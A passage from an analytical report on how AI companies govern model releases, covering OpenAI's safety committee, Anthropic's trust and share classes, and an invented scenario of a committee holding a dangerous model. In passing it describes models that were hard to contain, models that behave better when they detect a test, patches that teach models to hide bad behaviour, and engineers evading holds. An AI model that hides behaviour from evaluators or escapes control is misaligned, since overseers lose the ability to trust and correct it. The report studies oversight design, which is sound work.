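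Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That may be too harsh on the staff who saw only one of the signs, since a large company gets many alerts and most are harmless. But one employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and a committee with its own staff could spot such a pattern when separate teams don't.

OpenAI slowed down afterwards and gave the SSC oversight of the investigation. It paused some training and testing when its next flagship model, Astra, approached the level of hacking ability that the Preparedness Framework calls critical. On 18 August it announced new safeguards, a revision of the framework and slower training in the meantime. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. It isn't clear whether the SSC demanded any of this or managers chose it themselves.

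OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, so it was writing the rules for Astra while building the model. It has since released Astra. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay, but they came after another company had gone to the police.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic (2026) completed its sale of shares to the public on 20 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, sets out five classes of stock:

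| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Up to 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
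| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which lets them elect the other three and decide stockholder proposals, but they can't remove the trust's four directors. Under Delaware's definition, the founders and the trust may both count as controlling stockholders.

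The founders vote their share as a group. If most of them can't agree, their votes are split the same way as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

The directors elected by the trust are a majority of the board only when all four of their seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post from early October (loops, 2026), listed only three: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis. The fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The chief executive broke ties under the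 rules at the time, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split three to three over a release.

### Who decides a release at Anthropic

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that the company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this process.

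Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plan to develop or release the model can go ahead. However, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The prospectus doesn't clearly name a final decision-maker.

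That exception gives the trustees a real veto, and it covers an argument that a company in a race will be tempted to use. But managers write the report, so they partly control how heavily it relies on that argument. Someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive should probably decide whether the exception applies.

Outside that exception, the trustees have little direct say. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. The directors have that authority, and four of them acting together could order Amodei to hold a model or could dismiss him. If dismissed, he would keep his board seat, because the founders choose who fills it.

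### Can the founders get rid of the trust?

Under the rules that loops describes, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. But Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the design in 2023, says that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

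If he is right, the trust's safety from the founders depends largely on the staff. The founders would face a meaningful obstacle in persuading thousands of people who may have joined Anthropic because of its mission. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the directors in 2023, and Anthropic's staff might likewise side with the founders against the trustees.

Outside stockholders can do little to defend the trust. Sharma explains that an investor or group can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. At the offering price, a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the agreement, but the founders would be unlikely to use theirs in a dispute they had started.

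### Is the trust strong enough?

Anthropic argues that each part of its structure guards against a different danger. The founders' votes stop investors from forcing the company to put profit first. The trust is a check on the founders, and its trustees hold no Anthropic equity. Anthropic (2026) made this point when the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, calling the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Amodei said at the stock market debut that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start.

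Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The other three trustees lead a global health charity, run a national security think tank and teach physics at Harvard, and one seat is empty. The two directors on the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, aren't AI specialists either, judging by the careers described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They would need expert staff to challenge a risk report by Anthropic's researchers. OpenAI's SSC also seems to lack staff, but Kolter and Christiano can at least question technical claims themselves.

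The founders also influence who oversees them. They helped select the first trustees, who then began choosing their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Dario Amodei's sister Daniela chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the board.

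The trust seems fairly strong in a slow dispute. If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei over a year, they could elect directors willing to replace him, although one of their four seats needs additional approvals. The trust is much weaker in a dispute over a release planned for next week, because the trustees would have to hear about the problem and then persuade or replace the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain important board actions. That right helps only if a release counts as one of those actions and reaches the board.

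Anthropic's directors also have more freedom to approve a risky model than OpenAI's. They must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public mission, while OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide a safety question. Anthropic's directors can therefore legally justify stopping a profitable release, or going ahead with one because the expected profit outweighs a small risk.

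### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis runs it and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can overrule him whether he decides to release a model or hold it back. Alphabet's board could overrule Pichai, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes that elect the board. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected the request.

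Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of its shareholder votes. The directors could legally order him to delay a model's release, but he could then replace them. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which owns xAI.

At Meta and xAI, nobody inside the company can reliably overrule the chief executive. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is easier to overrule because Larry Page and Sergey Brin control the company's votes, but they have no special duty to put safety first. Managers at all three companies hold back models that they consider unsafe, and a careful chief executive may stop more releases than a weak committee would. Whether anyone can overrule the chief executive therefore matters only when the chief executive wants to go ahead with a release.

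### When employees doubt their own models

The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models well beyond their public ones, and some had been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether future models should be kept internal permanently.

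OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and that a model isn't safe just because it stays internal. The report doesn't establish how many employees share these doubts, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal models, since the models responsible had not been released.

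If the companies keep their strongest models for internal use, the power to block releases will matter less. Anthropic's policy covers development plans as well as releases, though the same two executives normally approve both. To stop internal use at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would have to rely on its broader right to approve safety decisions, whose limits are not public. Either company could clarify this by writing down who can stop internal use of a model and how quickly that person must be told about a failed test.

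### Do money and staff pull companies back to profit?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that unusual corporate structures won't keep AI companies committed to a public mission. The companies need enormous amounts of capital and staff from a small pool of talent. Investors can withhold money and employees can leave, so both groups can pressure a company to return to pursuing profit, whatever its founding documents require.

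The reversal of Altman's removal in 2023 closely fits this argument. So does OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, because it removed a cap on investors' profits. Anthropic has also become less willing to slow down alone. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that it will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

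Other evidence fits less well. The attorneys general made OpenAI accept a mission-only rule just as investors were gaining more rights, so a regulator with leverage can counter investors' influence. Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from a wide release when it kept a version of Mythos from the general public in April 2026. It lost less because Fable 5 followed two months later, but a company that cared only about profit would have had less reason to wait.

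The argument also depends on employees pushing for profit. OpenAI's employees did so in 2023, though not all of them for the money. If the Axios report is right, many employees would now support a halt. Their power to leave would then help a board that wanted to stop a release, because a chief executive who ignored the board could lose the researchers the company depends on. But Anthropic's new stockholders and OpenAI's planned share sale give employees a reason to oppose a halt, since those whose shares are easy to sell have more to lose from a long delay.

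## How would these designs handle a disputed model release?

Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in ten days, and one of its evaluators finds that the model can help people make a biological weapon. The case and its figures are invented. The evaluator gave the model 40 tasks with its safeguards on, and on nine of them it gave help that she thinks an untrained person could use. The chief executive thinks the tasks were unrealistic and wants to keep the release date.

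The board has seven directors. The chief executive and two others own large stakes in the company, and the other four own almost nothing. Three of those four sit on a standing release committee that can put any model on hold, and the fourth is their substitute.

### Days 0 to 2: report, recusal and hold

On day 0 the evaluator files her report through an anonymous channel like the one SB 53 requires. Her manager could bury it by calling it a scientific disagreement and scheduling a discussion for day 12, so the software sends a copy directly to the committee's chair. The software also saves the raw test results and a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

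She can also stop some things herself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a government-led project to build human-level AI, would let any technical employee halt a training run immediately. The employee would have to justify the halt in writing within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The plan compares this to the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. Our evaluator has ten days, so she freezes only steps that are hard to undo, such as copying the model to a partner's servers.

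On day 1, the chief executive and the two directors with large stakes hand the matter to the committee. Delaware's rules on self-dealing probably wouldn't require this, so the company needs its own rule, such as barring from the decision any director who would lose more than $1 million if the share price fell by 1%. A director with $2 billion in shares would lose $20 million. The two directors might still spend the week phoning committee members, so they are allowed to contribute only facts, in writing, to all the members at once.

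On day 2 the committee imposes an interim hold that expires on day 17, a week after the planned release. The hold does little harm before day 10, because the company wasn't going to release the model until then. The committee can therefore investigate early reports with little delay to the release. A manager who wants the model released has a reason to withhold bad news until the last day, when any hold would delay the release.

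Engineers could try to evade the hold by slightly modifying the model and releasing it under another name. The bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) addresses this by applying an emergency order to any model made by modifying the original's weights, unless the order provides otherwise. The committee copies that clause for its hold.

### Days 3 to 15: retest, answer and decision

An outside team repeats the tests between days 3 and 9. As in the Gujarat experiment, the committee draws the testers at random from a list of qualified teams and pays them a flat fee from a fund set aside in advance. Managers might give the testers a version that engineers have quietly repaired, so the testers check the model's fingerprint against the one from day 0. Managers could also delay access until the hold runs out, so the hold lengthens by a day for each day of delay.

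The testers repeat the evaluator's tasks and also write their own, in case hers were flawed. A model may behave better when it detects a test, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. Here, the model gives dangerous help in six of the 40 original tasks and in several of the testers' own.

The chief executive receives the results on day 9 and answers on day 12. This provides the hearing that fair process requires, though the hearing is about the model, not the chief executive's honesty. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier seven days to report that a model had become too risky, the developer seven days to reply, and the verifier another seven to judge the reply. That could take 21 days, so a committee facing a release in ten days needs a faster timetable.

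The chief executive says that much of the information is in textbooks and that engineers have built a filter that blocks all nine of the evaluator's tasks. The filter may work well, or the engineers may have trained it to block those nine tasks and little else. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that hasty patches can teach a model to hide bad behaviour. So the testers try the filter on questions the engineers have never seen. The committee also sets a page limit for the company's answer, because a 600-page reply on the final evening would be hard to check.

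On day 14 the committee publishes a written decision to staff. The decision renews the hold until day 24, but ends it sooner if the testers get dangerous help in no more than one of 200 new attempts. The committee borrows the idea of setting such a condition from the FRONTIER Act, which requires emergency orders to state the conditions for lifting them. Such conditions are rare in practice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained when it could start again.

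Two of the three committee members can impose or renew a hold, but all three must agree to release a model that has failed a retest. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly recommends simple majorities for reversible decisions and larger majorities for potentially irreversible ones. The three recused directors might then persuade a fourth to help them dissolve the committee. The company's charter should forbid that while a hold is in force, but a controlling stockholder could still replace the directors, as CBS's committee feared.

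On day 15 the chair notifies the regulator. The company's lawyers might say that it has nothing to report, and they could be right. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the existing deadlines:

- California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents.
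- The EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

These deadlines all start with an incident, and a bad test result before release probably isn't one. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Until a law like that passes, the company can itself require the chair to report any hold longer than a week, whether or not management approves. An official who knows the model is already on hold also has less reason to issue a rushed emergency order.

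### How long should a hold last?

The committee can use a simple rule to check whether a hold is worth its cost. Stop for d days if

p × H × r > (1 − p) × C × d

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm it would cause, r is the share of that harm the hold would prevent, and C is the cost of each day's delay. The left side is the expected harm the hold would prevent. The right side is the expected cost of delay, counting only the cases where the model is safe, because the company shouldn't be earning money from a dangerous one.

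Suppose p is 2%, H is $50 billion, r is 0.5 and C is $20 million. The hold would prevent an expected $500 million of harm and cost an expected $19.6 million a day, so it would break even at about 25 days. If p were only 0.5%, it would break even at about six days.

A retest can change p a lot. Assume that the testers would detect a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly fail a safe model 20% of the time. Starting from 2%, the results would be:

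| Evidence | Chance the danger is real | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report only | 2% | About 25 days |
| Model passes the retest | 0.5% | About 6 days |
| Model fails the retest | 7.5% | About 100 days |

The break-even point is the longest hold worth its cost, but the best hold is usually much shorter because most of the benefit comes from the time needed to test and fix the model. Ten extra days that raised r only from 0.5 to 0.55 would prevent $50 million of expected harm but cost $196 million.

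A committee that reached day 25 with the same figures could apply the rule again and approve another 25 days, then another, because it would count the same prevented harm each time. Renewals should therefore depend on something new, such as a failed retest that raises p or a promising repair that needs another week. The Supreme Court set a similar limit on the SEC's trading suspensions. In the invented case, the failed retest and the untested filter are both new.

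### Where the rule fails

The rule treats a catastrophe as a very large loss. That is reasonable for damage that someone can repair or pay for, since a company making many releases can offset losses on some with gains on others. But it makes no sense for a disaster that kills millions of people or leaves humans permanently unable to control AI, because no later success could make up for it.

For harms like these, a company could set a maximum acceptable risk and refuse to exceed it, regardless of what it would lose by delaying a release. American nuclear regulation works roughly this way. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. But today's AI tests are too imprecise to show that a risk is that low. Even a model that passed the retest above would have a 0.5% chance of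 being dangerous. A strict limit could therefore block releases until researchers develop better tests. According to the plan, pauses are likely to be necessary.

Another problem is that nobody really knows p. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it, and two experts might reasonably differ by a factor of ten. The committee can instead ask how large p would have to be to justify a hold. With the figures above, a seven-day hold is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is more than about 1 in 180, and a one-day hold if it is more than about 1 in 1,250. Committee members may not agree on a number, but they can often agree on whether p is above such a threshold. The low threshold for a one-day hold is also a good argument for letting any evaluator stop a release briefly.

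The most serious problem for this report's subject is that the chief executive's staff would supply the figures, since they know the revenue forecasts and ran most of the safety tests. They could shorten the break-even without telling an obvious lie. If they put p at 0.5% and C at $40 million, it would fall from 25 days to three. If they left p and C alone but counted only the harm that the company itself would have to pay for, say $5 billion of the $50 billion, it would fall to about two and a half days.

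Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged a version of this problem when he called for outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from the company's safety reports. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlighted this line because it distinguishes a report's length from its completeness.

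The committee can set C in advance, for example at the average daily revenue of the company's last major model, and use the full harm to everyone for H. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would also have a team with no say over releases estimate the risk, because people who want a particular decision tend to adjust the estimate to suit it. That team should report to the committee and give a range for p. If a hold is worthwhile at the top of the range but not at the bottom, a short hold to narrow the range is probably best.

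### If the company is publishing the weights

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can remove the safeguards. The harm can then continue for years, so H is larger. If H doubles to $100 billion, the break-even doubles to about 51 days. The vote to publish should need all three members, even if the model passed its retest. The upload should need two digital keys, one of them held by the committee, so that an executive can't end the dispute by publishing the weights alone.

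The company could also keep the weights private and let defenders use the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice as a game between an attacker and a defender. When both got each new model at once, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as models advanced from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, and the defender was hardly better off. Giving the defender a head start was the better choice across the range of costs the paper examined.

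The result depends on keeping the model away from the attacker during the head start. That may be hard, since officials suspected that one of the organisations with access to Mythos had ties to China. A head start of a few weeks would also help less against the biological weapon in the invented case, because defenders can repair software within days but a vaccine usually takes much longer.

Waiting also carries safety risks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models how long to withhold open weights, and counts both the cost of delay and the harm that accumulates before release against waiting. Attackers may already be using other tools, and defenders are less prepared for them without the new model. A committee should therefore ask what attackers can already get before it assumes that withholding the model is safe.

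### If the company uses the model only internally

The chief executive might accept the hold on public release but give the model to every engineer in the company. Internal use is much less risky than release for a danger such as help with biological weapons, because the users are known employees. But if the model might escape control, internal use could be almost as risky as release, since internal models often run with fewer safeguards and more permissions. In that case, a hold that covers only the release would prevent very little harm, so r would be close to zero.

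Outsiders would probably never learn of the dispute. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information about internal models, but only regulation could force companies to provide it. The problem may grow if companies increasingly keep their best models to themselves to gain an advantage over competitors, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues they may.

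The hold should specify which internal uses it covers. The committee could let 20 safety researchers study the model in an isolated system while forbidding its use for writing code or training other models. An independent person should check the access logs each day, because managers could otherwise give other employees access by classifying them as safety researchers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited employees' use of a new model and will try waiting two weeks before it uses frontier models to train their successors.

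The chief executive can reasonably counter that a stronger model could help researchers solve the safety problem faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyzes mathematically when in a model's development a company should pause to learn. Learning early protects more of the development that follows, while waiting may make the research more productive and the results less likely to be out of date. But the company is exposed to danger while it waits. The paper concludes that waiting is better only if stronger models speed up safety research and early findings would have lost their value. Even then, the benefit must outweigh the protection lost by waiting. The chief executive should have to provide evidence for both conditions, and the committee could start by testing the claim with the 20 researchers.

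### If a competitor is about to release

Suppose a competitor will release a similar model on day 12. Each day of delay then costs more, because customers may switch. The hold may also prevent less harm, because an attacker could use the competitor's model. If C doubles to $40 million and r halves to 0.25, the break-even falls from 25 days to about six.

The argument is legitimate but easy to exaggerate, because the chief executive may not know how capable the competitor's model is or whether it will come out on time. The committee should keep r at 0.5 until the testers can try the same questions on the competitor's released model. If that model refuses them, the argument about r fails, and the company has learned that a safer product is possible. If it answers them, the chair should tell the regulator, because both models are now a public problem.

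Every company can make the same argument about every other company, so all of them may release models that they would each prefer to hold back. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and gave this kind of collective action problem as its reason, according to Zhang and colleagues. A company can't solve this problem alone, but a regulator with power over all the competitors would do much better.

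Companies have recently delayed models despite competition. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. In November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that responsible practices spread because other companies copy them to attract staff and customers, though he has an interest in believing this. Executives announced both delays themselves, so these cases show that competition doesn't rule out a delay, but not that a committee could impose one on an unwilling chief executive.

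### Automatic triggers or the committee's judgment?

In the invented case, the committee had to vote before the hold began. The company could instead have decided months earlier that any model failing a particular test would stay on hold automatically. Many AI companies' safety policies contain promises of this kind, called if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further.

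Automatic triggers are most useful when people see a danger but don't act. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and later died. Passengers walked past him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. That figure is rough because language models classified the incidents and a database of incidents leaves out harms that someone prevented. But a release committee under pressure from colleagues could easily behave like those passengers, with each member waiting for another to object.

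A vague trigger for pausing development gives little protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to "pause development when necessary" without stating precisely what would make a pause necessary. Companies can also abandon a clear trigger. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, METR's policy director worried that without "binary thresholds" the accepted risk would rise gradually, with no single increase large enough to cause alarm.

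Precise triggers also have problems. Engineers can train a model to pass a known test, and tests can't be written for dangers nobody has imagined. Results can also be unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. A trigger that depended on proof of danger would not have required them.

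A committee can handle unclear results and choose a response that fits. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for responding to dangerous models, describes a range of measures, the most extreme being emergency shutdown. But a committee's power depends on its legal position. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) notes that an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, effectively ended in 2022 after three years.

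It makes sense for a trigger to start the hold and for the committee to decide when it ends. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, described by Zhang and colleagues, combines the two in a similar way. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs extra protection and oversight, while crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on its development or release. In the invented case, dangerous help in more than two of the 40 tasks would freeze the release key on day 0. If the committee did nothing, the model would stay on hold until the retest, so no one would gain by delaying its meeting. The committee could still impose a hold when no trigger applied.

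### Could a faction or a competitor misuse the veto?

Anyone who can stop a release can use that power to hurt the company. Two committee members who want a new chief executive could block every major model until investors lose patience. A director might have friends or investments at a competitor, or an employee might be working for one. Using the figures above, a week of needless delay costs $140 million, and a competitor might gain much of that. Perez stresses that anyone designing a way to stop a system has to plan for people using that power wrongly as well as failing to use it.

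*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers letting employees only request a pause, which another team would quickly review. It prefers an immediate halt because some dangers might develop within hours, and it limits sabotage by requiring senior approval to continue the halt after the first hour. The same approach works for a release. One evaluator can delay it by a day and the committee by a week, but neither can delay it much longer unless outside testers whom they didn't choose find a problem. Committee members should also have to disclose ties to competitors and step aside under the same rule that excluded the two large shareholders.

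This doesn't stop a faction from raising a new concern each week. A company could limit the total delay to 14 days per model unless a retest fails, which would cap the loss at $280 million. But testers might miss a real danger, and the committee would then have to allow the release. The limit should therefore not apply when the model's weights will be published or when managers have withheld evidence.

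The company should not punish people whose warnings turn out to be wrong. If the chance of real danger is 2%, 49 out of 50 warnings will be false alarms, and the rule still justifies holding the model for a week each time. An evaluator who expects to lose her job over a false alarm will wait until she is certain, and by then the company may have released the model. The company should discipline someone only if it can prove that they invented evidence or hid a tie to a competitor. A director who repeatedly votes for holds that outside testers don't support is a harder case, and the other directors may reasonably replace that person once no hold is in force.
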